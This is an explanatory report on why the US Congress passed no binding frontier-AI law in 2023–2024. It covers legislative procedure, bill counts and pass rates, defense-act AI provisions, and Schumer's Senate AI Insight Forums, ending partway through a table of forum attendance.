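# What the US Congress did about frontier AI in 2023 and 2024

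## How Congress makes law, and what a deep coalition means

During 2023 and 2024, members of Congress from both parties said repeatedly that the most powerful AI systems could do serious harm and that the federal government should regulate them. Senators held hearings and private forums, and members of both chambers introduced several hundred bills that touched on AI, but Congress passed no law that binds the companies building the most capable systems. The main federal requirements came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. One interpretation is that support in Congress was wide but weak, and the order substituted for a law that never had a majority behind it. Another is that the support was real, but the rules of Congress, the calendar and disagreement about remedies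 kept it from producing a law. Choosing between them requires knowing how a bill becomes law and how a strong coalition differs from a large one.

### Why frontier AI reached Congress in 2023

"Frontier AI" meant general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. In 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, gave the term a fuller definition. The definition covered highly capable "foundation models" (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon or evading human control.

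The word "could" matters because Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models on the market in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have such capabilities, and they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether the next generation did. They suggested using the amount of computation that went into training as a first way to identify the right models, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. Anyone drafting a bill therefore first had to decide whom it covered.

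A series of public events brought frontier AI to Congress's attention. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members, traced the renewed debate over guardrails to technical advances since 2017 and the public release of tools such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022. In February 2023 the *New York Times* put a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", on its front page. A former congressional staffer, writing for the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics (2024), recalled that technology journalism had caught lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different." On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It had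 27,565 signatures by early May.

On 16 May a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Hendrix's rush *Transcript* (2023) records the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, saying that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the public had barely heard of the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the government license the most capable models. Blumenthal called the senators' approach "very deeply and broadly bipartisan". Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, was more guarded and reminded his colleagues that the Senate's founders had meant it to slow things down. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence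 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, the heads of other leading laboratories and prominent scientists had signed it.

Law firms that followed these events for their clients reported broad agreement. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) found "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI at a July hearing, the Judiciary Committee's fifth on the subject that year. In October, Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) judged it likely that at least some targeted AI legislation could soon become law. Such firms have an interest in telling clients that new rules are coming, but they were reporting what senators said in public. Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI*, on the May hearings, noted that senators and witnesses agreed that government should regulate AI but disagreed about how and how far, a difference that turned out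 to matter.

### From introduction to signature

A bill becomes law when the House of Representatives (435 members) and the Senate (100) pass it in identical words and the President signs it. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the stages of this process. Most bills fail at one of these stages without anyone voting against them.

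After a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, or in the House sometimes to several committees at once. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. A bill that the chair passes over usually goes no further, without a vote or a stated reason. If the chair takes it up, the committee may hold hearings, but the markup matters more. At this meeting, members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely schedule a markup unless they expect a majority to approve the bill, so bills that fail in committee usually do so because they never get a markup, not because they lose a vote.

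A bill that clears committee next needs floor time, and many never get it. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills do. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Otherwise they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of the thirteen seats, to write terms for the debate. If the House votes to adopt those terms, the bill needs only a simple majority to pass.

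The Senate works differently, because no ordinary rule lets a simple majority end debate. Senators who oppose a bill can filibuster it by keeping debate open indefinitely, or threatening to. To stop them, at least sixteen senators must sign a motion for "cloture", the Senate must wait two days of session, and then three-fifths of all senators, normally sixty, must vote for the motion. Up to thirty more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Opponents can filibuster the motion to take the bill up as well as the bill itself, so supporters may have to go through this twice. The Senate can move faster by unanimous consent, but a single senator can refuse it. The majority leader may be reluctant to give several days of floor time to a bill of middling importance, and that can stop the bill even if it has enough votes.

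A bill passed by one chamber must also pass the other, where a different chair and different leaders decide again whether to advance it. If the second chamber changes the text, the two must agree on one version, either by trading amendments or through a joint committee. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Bills unfinished at the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next one.

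Sponsors try to get around much of this by attaching smaller measures to "must-pass" bills, such as the annual defense authorization and government funding legislation, which members cannot easily let fail. AI law has depended heavily on this route. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, and Congress had enacted fewer than thirty by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in defense or spending legislation. None of the enacted measures created broad regulatory powers over AI. But House amendments must normally stick to the subject of the bill they amend unless the Rules Committee's terms waive that requirement, and the lawmakers who negotiate the final text can drop an attached measure to protect the rest of the bill.

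### Party control and the speakership

In the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024), the Senate opened with 48 Democrats, three independents who caucused with them and 49 Republicans. The House opened with 222 Republicans, 212 Democrats and one vacancy.

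With these numbers, neither party could pass an AI law alone. A bill backed by all 51 senators on the Democratic side still needed nine Republicans for cloture, and then a Republican House leadership willing to schedule it. A bill that Republican leaders brought up under suspension with their whole party behind it would have needed about 68 Democrats if everyone voted.

House Republicans also had trouble keeping a leader. The Speaker presides over the House and, with the rest of the majority leadership, largely controls its agenda. The Congressional Research Service's *Speakers of the House* (2023) records that Kevin McCarthy won the post in January 2023 only on the fifteenth ballot. To win, he gave every member the power to force a vote on removing the Speaker, according to McGraw Hill's *Republicans Successfully Choose New Speaker of the House* (2023). On 3 October, after McCarthy had worked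 with Democrats to avoid a government shutdown, eight Republicans joined 208 Democrats to remove him, 216 to 210. His temporary replacement could do little except preside over the election of a successor. International IDEA's *United States of America* (2023) says the work of the House was frozen until members elected Mike Johnson on 25 October, five days before Biden signed the executive order.

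The lasting effect of the Speaker's removal was probably on incentives. Eight members had just shown that they could bring down a Speaker for passing legislation with the other party's votes, and any AI law needed those votes. The three weeks the House spent without a Speaker cannot by themselves explain the absence of a statute over twenty-four months.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

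An executive order is a written directive from the President, mostly to federal agencies. It is attractive because it needs no vote in Congress. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under the Constitution or on powers that Congress has delegated, and courts can review whether it does. A statute can create a new duty for private companies, a new agency to enforce it and a new penalty. To do something similar by order, a president usually has to find an existing statute that grants the authority.

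A second difference is that only Congress can appropriate funds, so an order can assign an agency new work but cannot increase its budget.

The third difference is permanence. Any president can revoke a predecessor's order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009, each within weeks of taking office. A statute is much harder to undo, because a president who dislikes it has to get a repeal through both chambers, past the same obstacles that make any law hard to pass. One way for supporters of an order to make it last is therefore to have Congress write it into statute.

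### Four signs of depth

A coalition's breadth is the number of people who voice a concern, and its depth is how far they agree on a specific text, make sacrifices to pass it and keep pressing after a defeat. Depth depends partly on private motives, which outsiders cannot see. But under the procedure described above, supporters who want a law must do certain things in public, and four of these are fairly easy to observe.

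- Agreement on one text. The two chambers must pass the same words, so members who share a worry but back rival drafts have nothing to pass together. Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, a running list by a former congressional staffer, described the AI bills of that Congress as "a scattered approach" in October 2023.
- Willingness to pay a cost. Speaking at a hearing or cosponsoring a bill is nearly free. Spending a week of Senate floor time is not, and neither is dropping a favorite provision or defying a party leader.
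- Support in both parties and both chambers. In the 118th Congress the arithmetic required it. One small example on Lenhart's list is a bill to assess whether AI could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons, which had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor in the Senate and a counterpart in the House.
- Persistence after defeat. When a Congress ends, supporters can reintroduce the bill, look for a must-pass bill to carry it, or let it go.

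Suppose a Democratic and a Republican senator introduce a Model Notice Act. Under the bill, any company that trains a model above a compute threshold, meaning a set number of calculations in training, must notify the Commerce Department thirty days before release and hand over its safety test results, or pay a fine. Seventy senators have said publicly that such models worry them, and thirty of those senators, half from each party, cosponsor the bill. Two House members introduce a bill with the same title that requires a license instead of a notice.

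The Senate committee marks up the act and approves it comfortably. The majority leader asks for unanimous consent, and one senator objects. Cloture would take a week that the leader wants to spend confirming judges, and the sponsors do not press for it. In December, the negotiators on the defense bill offer to include the act if the fines are removed. The sponsors refuse, and the act lapses. In the next Congress, the Democratic sponsor reintroduces it with eight cosponsors.

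The coalition is broad but fairly shallow. It has seventy senators and an agreed text in the Senate, but no text shared by both chambers. It includes both parties in the Senate, but the only evidence from the House is two members who want something else. Support has not lasted, and most of the cosponsors have drifted away. How much the sponsors would give up for the bill is the hardest thing to judge. Nobody fought for floor time, which counts against depth. The sponsors refused to drop the fines, which could mean that they cared about enforcement or that they found a clean defeat more comfortable than a partial law. Knowing what they did the following week would help settle which.

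In a variant of this example, the committee chair dislikes the bill and never calls a markup. The act still lapses, and the public record shows even less, with no committee vote, no floor objection and no offer from the defense negotiators. But the thirty cosponsors never had the chance to give up floor time or trade away the fines, so an observer could no longer count their failure to do so against them. The observer would have to judge them by what they could still do without the chair, such as publicly pressing for a markup, settling on one text with the House sponsors, or trying to attach the act to the defense bill themselves.

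## What Congress introduced and what it enacted

The Model Notice Act is invented, but most real AI bills of 2023 and 2024 lapsed in much the same way. The usual source for the numbers is the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It counts 171 AI-related bills proposed in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024. Four passed both chambers in 2024.

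Congress's attention to AI grew much faster than its legislative output. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Committee reports in the 118th Congress mentioned AI 136 times, 84 percent more than in the previous Congress and the most of any Congress since at least 2001.

### How the counts work

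Stanford HAI searches legislative databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the full text of bills, so a bill that mentions AI once in a list of technologies counts the same as a bill that regulates it. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) tried to correct for this by grading enacted laws for relevance. It gave a "high" rating to a 2022 law requiring AI training for federal employees, a "medium" rating to a defense authorization with several sections on AI, and a "low" rating to a spending act that only encouraged agencies to consider workforce training in fields such as AI. Of the 28 AI-related laws that the sampled countries enacted in 2023, two were rated "high".

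The search also misses bills about deepfakes or "automated decision systems" if their text never uses the search phrase. The bigger omission, which Stanford HAI points out, concerns large packages. The annual defense authorization is recorded as one bill, although it includes smaller bills that members first proposed separately. If a senator's AI bill becomes a section of the defense act, its text is law, but the count shows one failed AI bill and one defense act. The number of laws therefore probably understates how much AI text Congress enacted.

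The 2024 edition counted 181 proposed bills for 2023, ten more than the 2025 edition, which does not explain the difference. A changed search rule or the removal of duplicates could account for it. The ten bills are under 6 percent of the total, and nothing below depends on them. Revisions like this are common in the series. Between the same two editions, the figure for state AI laws enacted in 2023 rose from 38 to 49. The 2026 edition changed its method for national laws and counts 25 US laws for 2016–2025, two fewer than the previous edition counted over a period one year shorter.

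Other trackers differ more, mostly because they count different things. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute whose tally the VCU Wilder School cites, counts bills that would do something about AI, such as restricting its use, requiring evaluations or directing an agency to study it. Lenhart's list, which Tech Policy Press helped to start in April 2023, covers only generative AI. The Center for Technological Responsibility's *Understanding AI Legislation* (2025) includes state bills as well as federal ones. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, in a poster for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, collected a smaller set of congressional bills and tracked the outcome of each. For an earlier period, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Bloomberg Government's count of all legislation that focused on AI or contained language about it.

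| Source | Scope | Period | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Congress | 2023–24 | 392 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | Congress | 2023 only | 181 |
| Brennan Center, cited by VCU Wilder School | Congress | 2023–24 | over 150 |
| Khan and colleagues | Congress | 2017–August 2025 | 150 |
| *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* | Congress | 2019–20 | 173 |
| Center for Technological Responsibility | Congress and the states | January 2023–January 2025 | over 1,000 |

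If the 2019–20 figure was compiled using roughly comparable methods, Congress already had a substantial number of AI bills before ChatGPT, and the total a little more than doubled in four years.

### What a pass rate of 1.8 percent means

Congress passed four of 221 AI bills in 2024, or 1.8 percent. The rate was lower in 2023, when Stanford HAI recorded only one passed bill. Over the two years, five of 392 bills passed, or 1.3 percent.

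These rates are close to the rate for bills in general. Members of the 118th Congress introduced roughly 16,000 bills, and 274 became law, or about 1.7 percent. At that rate, the 392 AI bills would have produced six or seven laws, and they produced five. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

Khan and colleagues report a wider gap, with an "action rate" (the share of bills that Congress either passed or voted down) of 4.23 percent for AI bills and 6.25 percent for all bills. But they count three AI bills passed and one declined out of 150, which is 2.7 percent. The rate also counts defeats as action, so the comparison is not a good measure of how often Congress enacts AI bills.

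Of the 150 bills in their count, 89 stalled in committee, and 26 saw no action after introduction. Another 13 reached a chamber's calendar and went no further. Only one bill lost a vote. As usual in Congress, most of the bills died without a vote, so it is impossible to tell from these totals how many a majority would have backed.

Khan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of which features predicted stalling. The number of sponsors stood out, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. They suggest that a broader coalition brings more debate, which slows a bill down. If this pattern is real, it counts against treating a long list of cosponsors as a sign of strength. But only four bills reached a deciding vote, so there was very little variation to fit the model to, and the result is at most a reason to look again with more data.

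So the pass rate is weak evidence about support. It does count against the idea that AI bills met unusual resistance, because they fared about as well as bills on other subjects. It also counts against the idea that Congress treated AI as an emergency, because leaders who believed the most alarming testimony of 2023 could have sped up a few bills, and there is no sign in the numbers that they did. Neither inference applies to any particular bill. A member can introduce a bill to start a negotiation, please a constituent or put a position on record, and the pass rate counts all of these equally.

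State legislatures enacted 131 AI-related laws in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. This shows that state legislators found AI rules they could agree on, but not that Congress was unusually reluctant, because states enact a far larger share of the bills they consider than Congress does. In 2023, states passed 38 AI bills against 150 proposed, about one in four, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's report.

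### What the bills would have done

Trackers sort the bills in different ways. The American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* sorts them into five classes by intent and puts a bill on border technology, for example, under "Enabling AI Use". Khan and colleagues use eight subjects, including deepfakes, job security and advanced AI. For a report about frontier developers, sorting the bills by who they would have required to act is more revealing.

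Many of the bills were directed at the government itself. Bills on government use set out how agencies should adopt AI, buy it or train staff for it, and defense bills did the same for the Pentagon. Research bills offered scientists money or computing resources, and study bills called for a report or a commission. The proposal on Lenhart's list to assess whether AI could help someone develop biological weapons was a study bill. It dealt with one of the gravest frontier risks, but its immediate product would have been an assessment.

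A second group of bills put duties on people and companies that publish AI-generated material. The Congressional Research Service cites the AI Disclosure Act of 2023, which would have required a disclaimer on any output of generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, would have enforced it. The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024 was one of several bills about campaigns. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images, including deepfakes, also began in this Congress.

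Another approach was to regulate companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about people. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have directed the FTC to make large companies assess the effects of such systems and try to eliminate or reduce any harm to consumers. It covered automated systems whether or not they used AI, and did not prohibit any particular use. The proposal had a Senate and a House version. Such pairs can appear in the counts as two bills, although normally at most one becomes law.

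Some of these bills would have applied to OpenAI or Google. A disclaimer rule, for example, would cover ChatGPT as well as a small image generator. But the duties would have depended on a system's output or use, and a company could have met them without testing a model for dangerous capabilities, reporting a training run or delaying a release. Far fewer bills would have imposed duties on companies for building very capable models.

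Only a few bills singled out the largest models. No tracker publishes a count of them, so any figure is an estimate, and ten is probably generous. Ten would be about 2.6 percent of the 392 bills in Stanford HAI's count, or under 7 percent of the Brennan Center's narrower set. The best-known proposal, the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley released in September 2023, was a one-page outline and not a bill, so neither total includes it. The Congressional Research Service found that many bills of this Congress and the next emphasized voluntary guidelines, best practices and reporting of evaluations that companies ran themselves. Its example of a compute threshold in practice came from Executive Order 14110.

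### The study of 204 bills

"When AI Meets AI", an article by Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan in the journal *AI & Society*, is the most systematic attempt to describe what Congress was proposing. Ha explained the study's design in *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast interview. It covers 204 bills from 2021 to 2024, which Ha selected using the Brennan Center's data and criteria and Congress's own website. Of these, 113 came from the House and 91 from the Senate, and Democrats sponsored roughly 70 percent.

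Ha did not sort the bills by hand. He fed their official summaries, usually 50 to 100 words each, into a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. The model treats every summary as a mixture of topics and every topic as a set of words with different probabilities. It then looks for the topics that best account for which words appear together. The researcher has to choose the number of topics in advance and name them afterwards. Ha tried several numbers, settled on five and named them as follows:

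- technology and innovation
- government operations and content regulation
- research and education
- data and digital governance
- healthcare and human services

The first two topics were prominent in both chambers. Frontier-model safety is not among the five. Its absence is consistent with the estimate above but does not confirm it, because a model limited to five topics will merge a rare subject into a larger one. A dozen bills on advanced AI models could easily have been grouped under "technology and innovation".

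Ha then measured the tone of each summary using a dictionary that marks words as positive or negative. House bills scored as more positive about AI than Senate bills, and Democratic bills as more positive than Republican ones. Democrats tended to focus on education and public welfare, and Republicans on national security, defense and reducing risk.

A positive score means that a bill's summary presents AI as an opportunity, not that its sponsor wanted fewer rules, so the party result can be compatible with Democrats favoring more regulation. A bill to promote "trustworthy" AI might well score as positive even if it imposed duties, and a Republican bill about Chinese military AI could score as negative without imposing any on American companies. Ha acknowledged that dictionaries miss context, that short summaries leave out details and that the topic names are his own interpretation.

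The sponsorship figures are better evidence than the tone of how deep the bipartisanship went. One party sponsored seven in ten of the bills, so the field is not yet evenly bipartisan, though the figure doesn't cover cosponsors and the study's first two years fall in a Congress with a Democratic House. Sponsors had written many bills but agreed too little on any one of them. Ha also noticed that many proposals covered the same subjects, and he advised legislators to consolidate them into fewer, well-made bipartisan bills.

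### What became law

Stanford HAI does not name the four bills that passed in 2024. One must be the defense authorization for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed that December and which contains many AI provisions. A reasonable guess is that the others are the year's two large spending packages and the law renewing the Federal Aviation Administration, since such bills tend to mention AI somewhere. If so, none of the four was chiefly about AI, and Congress would have passed some version of each even if ChatGPT had never existed. The single bill recorded for 2023 is probably the defense authorization for fiscal 2024.

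*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, counts 147 AI-related laws or distinct parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from defense authorization acts and 36 from 19 other laws. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 contained the most, and the previous Congress had drafted it largely before ChatGPT came out. Public concern about AI surged in 2023, but the defense authorization acts passed that year and the next contained fewer AI provisions.

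The two defense acts of the 118th Congress continued an established pattern. One provision of the fiscal 2024 act required the Defense Department's chief AI officer to design, within ninety days, a pilot program using AI to improve aerial refueling and fuel management. Another required a faster way to check whether commercial products could meet military needs.

In December 2023, the 118th Congress passed the fiscal 2024 act, in which the text of the refueling program mentions artificial intelligence. Law-firm commentary has wrongly described the fiscal 2025 act, passed a year later, as containing that Congress's first AI provisions.

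The fiscal 2025 act went further. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 22 sections and one whole subtitle on AI or closely related systems. Many cover routine military matters, such as distance-learning courses in machine learning, AI tools for auditing the Pentagon's accounts and a contest between target-recognition algorithms. Others concern serious dangers. The act requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a review, covering AI, of ways to protect against biological attacks. It declares a national policy that AI must not undermine human decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. It also sets up an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI systems against attack.

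Section 225 comes closest to the debate over frontier AI. It directs a council of Defense Department officials to assess AI models for national security risks, work out how to prevent adversaries from accessing them without authorization, and recommend legislation. It does not require developers such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to secure their models or submit them for assessment.

Across the list, the duties likewise fall on the Defense Department, the armed services and the intelligence agencies. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon may be affected through its contract terms, but it accepts those by choosing to bid. The wider record since 2020 looks similar. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the 147 provisions mostly called for studies, evaluations, support for research and training, meetings of interested parties and further policy. Very few placed concrete requirements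 on AI systems.

The executive branch created the AI Safety Institute, and the Congressional Research Service's account of the main federal AI laws lists no act establishing it. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the institute a basis in statute, but it did not pass. An appropriation could pay for the institute's staff and testing equipment but could not oblige a company to hand over a model.

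The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* tracked enacted laws affecting the development and deployment of AI between 2023 and 2025. It found 27 state laws and one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was enacted in May 2025 under the next Congress, so the federal count for 2023 and 2024 is zero. The 118th Congress enacted no law requiring a private company to do anything because it was developing a frontier model.

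## The case for agreement first: the Senate AI Insight Forums and the 2024 roadmap

On 21 June 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His position gave him the most say over what reached the Senate floor. He proposed that senators first learn about AI together, from experts who disagreed with one another, and that committees write the laws afterwards. He set no deadline but expected the work to take months, not years (CSIS, 2023).

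### Why Schumer wanted forums before bills

The speech introduced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of principles for AI legislation. SAFE stands for security (of the country and of people's jobs), accountability for harmful uses, the foundations of democracy, and explainability, meaning that users should be able to learn why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer called innovation the "North Star" and defended safeguards partly on the grounds that a frightened public might otherwise turn against the technology. The most specific duty he proposed was for companies to develop a simple way to explain their systems' answers. He listed losing control of AI among the dangers, but the framework had no test, license or reporting rule to address it.

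Schumer argued that AI needed a new process partly because it did not belong to any one committee. He said he would rely on the chairs of at least five: Commerce, Homeland Security, Rules, Intelligence and Judiciary. Senators also lacked background in AI. On health care or defense they could build on decades of earlier law, but with AI even the experts were unsure what questions lawmakers should ask. He also thought ordinary hearings, where each member has five minutes and may change the subject, would be too slow to produce good policy before the technology changed again.

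Schumer ran the process with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, and that summer they arranged three briefings for senators, one of them classified. The four had agreed on how to proceed, but they did not share one view of the danger. Rounds wanted to make his colleagues comfortable with AI so that "it's not a boogeyman", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Young told the Associated Press that he had joined to make sure Congress acted, but no more broadly than circumstances required.

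This was a reasonable plan, since most Senate bills need sixty votes and one written by Democrats alone might have been seen as partisan before any Republican had read it. Rounds gave a related reason in December, when he said the group had "five or six" bills in mind but declined to name them. He told reporters that committees would be less willing to take up the ideas if the four claimed "pride of ownership" early, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). But the plan left other senators with no text to support or oppose.

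### Who was in the room

The group held nine Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023, and more than 150 experts took part. The first was introductory, and the other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk, and national security. The press and the public could not attend any of them.

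According to Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, the senators planned two three-hour sessions of guided questions for the first forum, with Schumer moderating in the morning and Rounds in the afternoon. Each of the 22 participants had three minutes to speak on any subject. Only the four hosts could ask them questions. Axios (2023) reported beforehand that other senators would be able to submit written questions but not speak. The schedule described the event as a dialogue between experts, and the AI Working Group later said it wanted them to challenge one another candidly. Later forums were shorter, usually two or three hours, with 15 to 21 experts.

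The guest list for the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Union presidents, civil rights leaders and a few researchers also attended. In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, a running record for Tech Policy Press, Miller (2023) counted about 60 percent of the participants as coming from prominent technology companies. The balance then shifted, and of the 108 participants in the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which in this count includes unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities.

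### The first forum: every hand goes up

More than 65 senators attended the first forum on 13 September, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer's first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*. Schumer told reporters that every participant raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*), and the show of hands became the most quoted result of the series.

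The show of hands also committed nobody to very much. A chief executive who wants a licensing agency can raise a hand, and so can one who wants existing regulators to issue guidance. Some participants at the meeting wanted a new AI agency, and others preferred to work through existing ones. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, an Associated Press report by Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), cites a person who was there as saying that Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licensing approach that some other companies favored. The same person thought there was broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, which would have been a more useful point of agreement if anyone had specified what it would involve.

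Schumer told reporters that participants had mentioned licensing and testing but that "no consensus emerged yet", according to Roll Call (2023). Eric Fanning, the head of an aerospace trade association, called the day "a framing conversation" and expected detailed proposals at later sessions. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said afterwards that the forum was extremely helpful.

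Eight months later, the AI Working Group described the same agreement differently. Schumer's question in September had been about regulation, but according to the summary attached to the group's roadmap, attendees had agreed that government had an important role in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". Both descriptions may fairly reflect what attendees meant, but the later one would be easier to satisfy by funding research.

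### The second forum: money, and a subject few wanted to raise

The second forum, on 24 October, was about innovation, and its guests included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr. Its main result was support for spending $32 billion in public money on AI, a sum one participant had called for at the first forum. On 25 October, Schumer reported in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan* that nearly everyone in the room regarded that sum as "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 had recommended annual non-defense spending of $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026 on.

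Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the letter calling for a six-month pause, was disappointed by the second forum. He told FedScoop that there had been "a great unwillingness to discuss large-scale risks" (*Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding*, 2023). He said he was the only speaker who really raised artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Another guest said outright that they should not talk about such things.

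This account comes from one participant, who had come to press the subject. The forum was about innovation, and the organizers had already planned a separate one on doomsday scenarios, so some of the reluctant guests may have been keeping to the agenda. But Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Miller that tension over how far to regulate was "very visible in the room", though it did not seem insurmountable. Rounds said that participants had disagreed about how to handle large language models, the systems behind tools such as ChatGPT. In debating regulation, participants seem mostly not to have discussed the risks that had brought frontier AI to the Senate's attention that spring.

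### The eighth forum: the probability of doom

The forum on the morning of 6 December covered those risks. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen or surpass the smartest humans. He said the aim was to consider "what guardrails, if any" should prevent long-term harm. He planned one hour on the risks and one on solutions.

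He began by asking each of the seventeen participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AGI being disastrous for humanity, and their "p(hope)". They had thirty seconds or less to answer. One participant told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal", and that people either gave answers "all over the place" or declined to answer.

Miller interviewed several of them afterwards. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could escape human control, had given a figure in the double digits but did not think the exact number mattered, since anything in that range was unacceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question. He called doom "a decision problem" because people would determine the outcome, not merely forecast it. Hodan Omaar, of the Information Technology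 and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the chance of doom in the same range as other unproven dangers, such as physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator.

Several participants put the risk at zero. Russell said these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest, such as those who worked for AI companies or invested in them. That pattern would be telling, but no list of the answers is public, and Russell, who had signed the pause letter, was a party to the argument. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since people who think AI is safe are more likely to go and work on it. Russell also complained that many people in the room said there was no risk, though nobody there claimed to know how to keep control of such systems. That complaint is harder to answer.

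Others argued about which danger to address first. Okezue Bell, president of the youth technology group Fidutam, said several people in the room thought that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger harms later. Schumer told reporters that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected.

His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) listed points on which he thought everyone could agree. One was that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against both short-term and long-term risks. Another was that research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, was key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. The roadmap's summary leaves out enforcement. According to the summary, participants "mostly agreed that more research and collaboration are necessary", and their concern about catastrophe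 "varied substantially". Given the range of answers that morning, the roadmap is probably closer than Schumer's statement to what participants said.

### How many senators kept coming

The AI Working Group invited every senator to every forum. Attendance fell sharply after the first, though the figures come from several sources and do not all measure the same thing. Miller provides the expert counts below and the senator counts for the last five forums. The senator count for the second forum comes from participants who spoke to VentureBeat, and the estimate for the fourth comes from a speaker quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

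| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Experts | Senators reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Introductory | 22 | More than 65 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | About 20, including the hosts |
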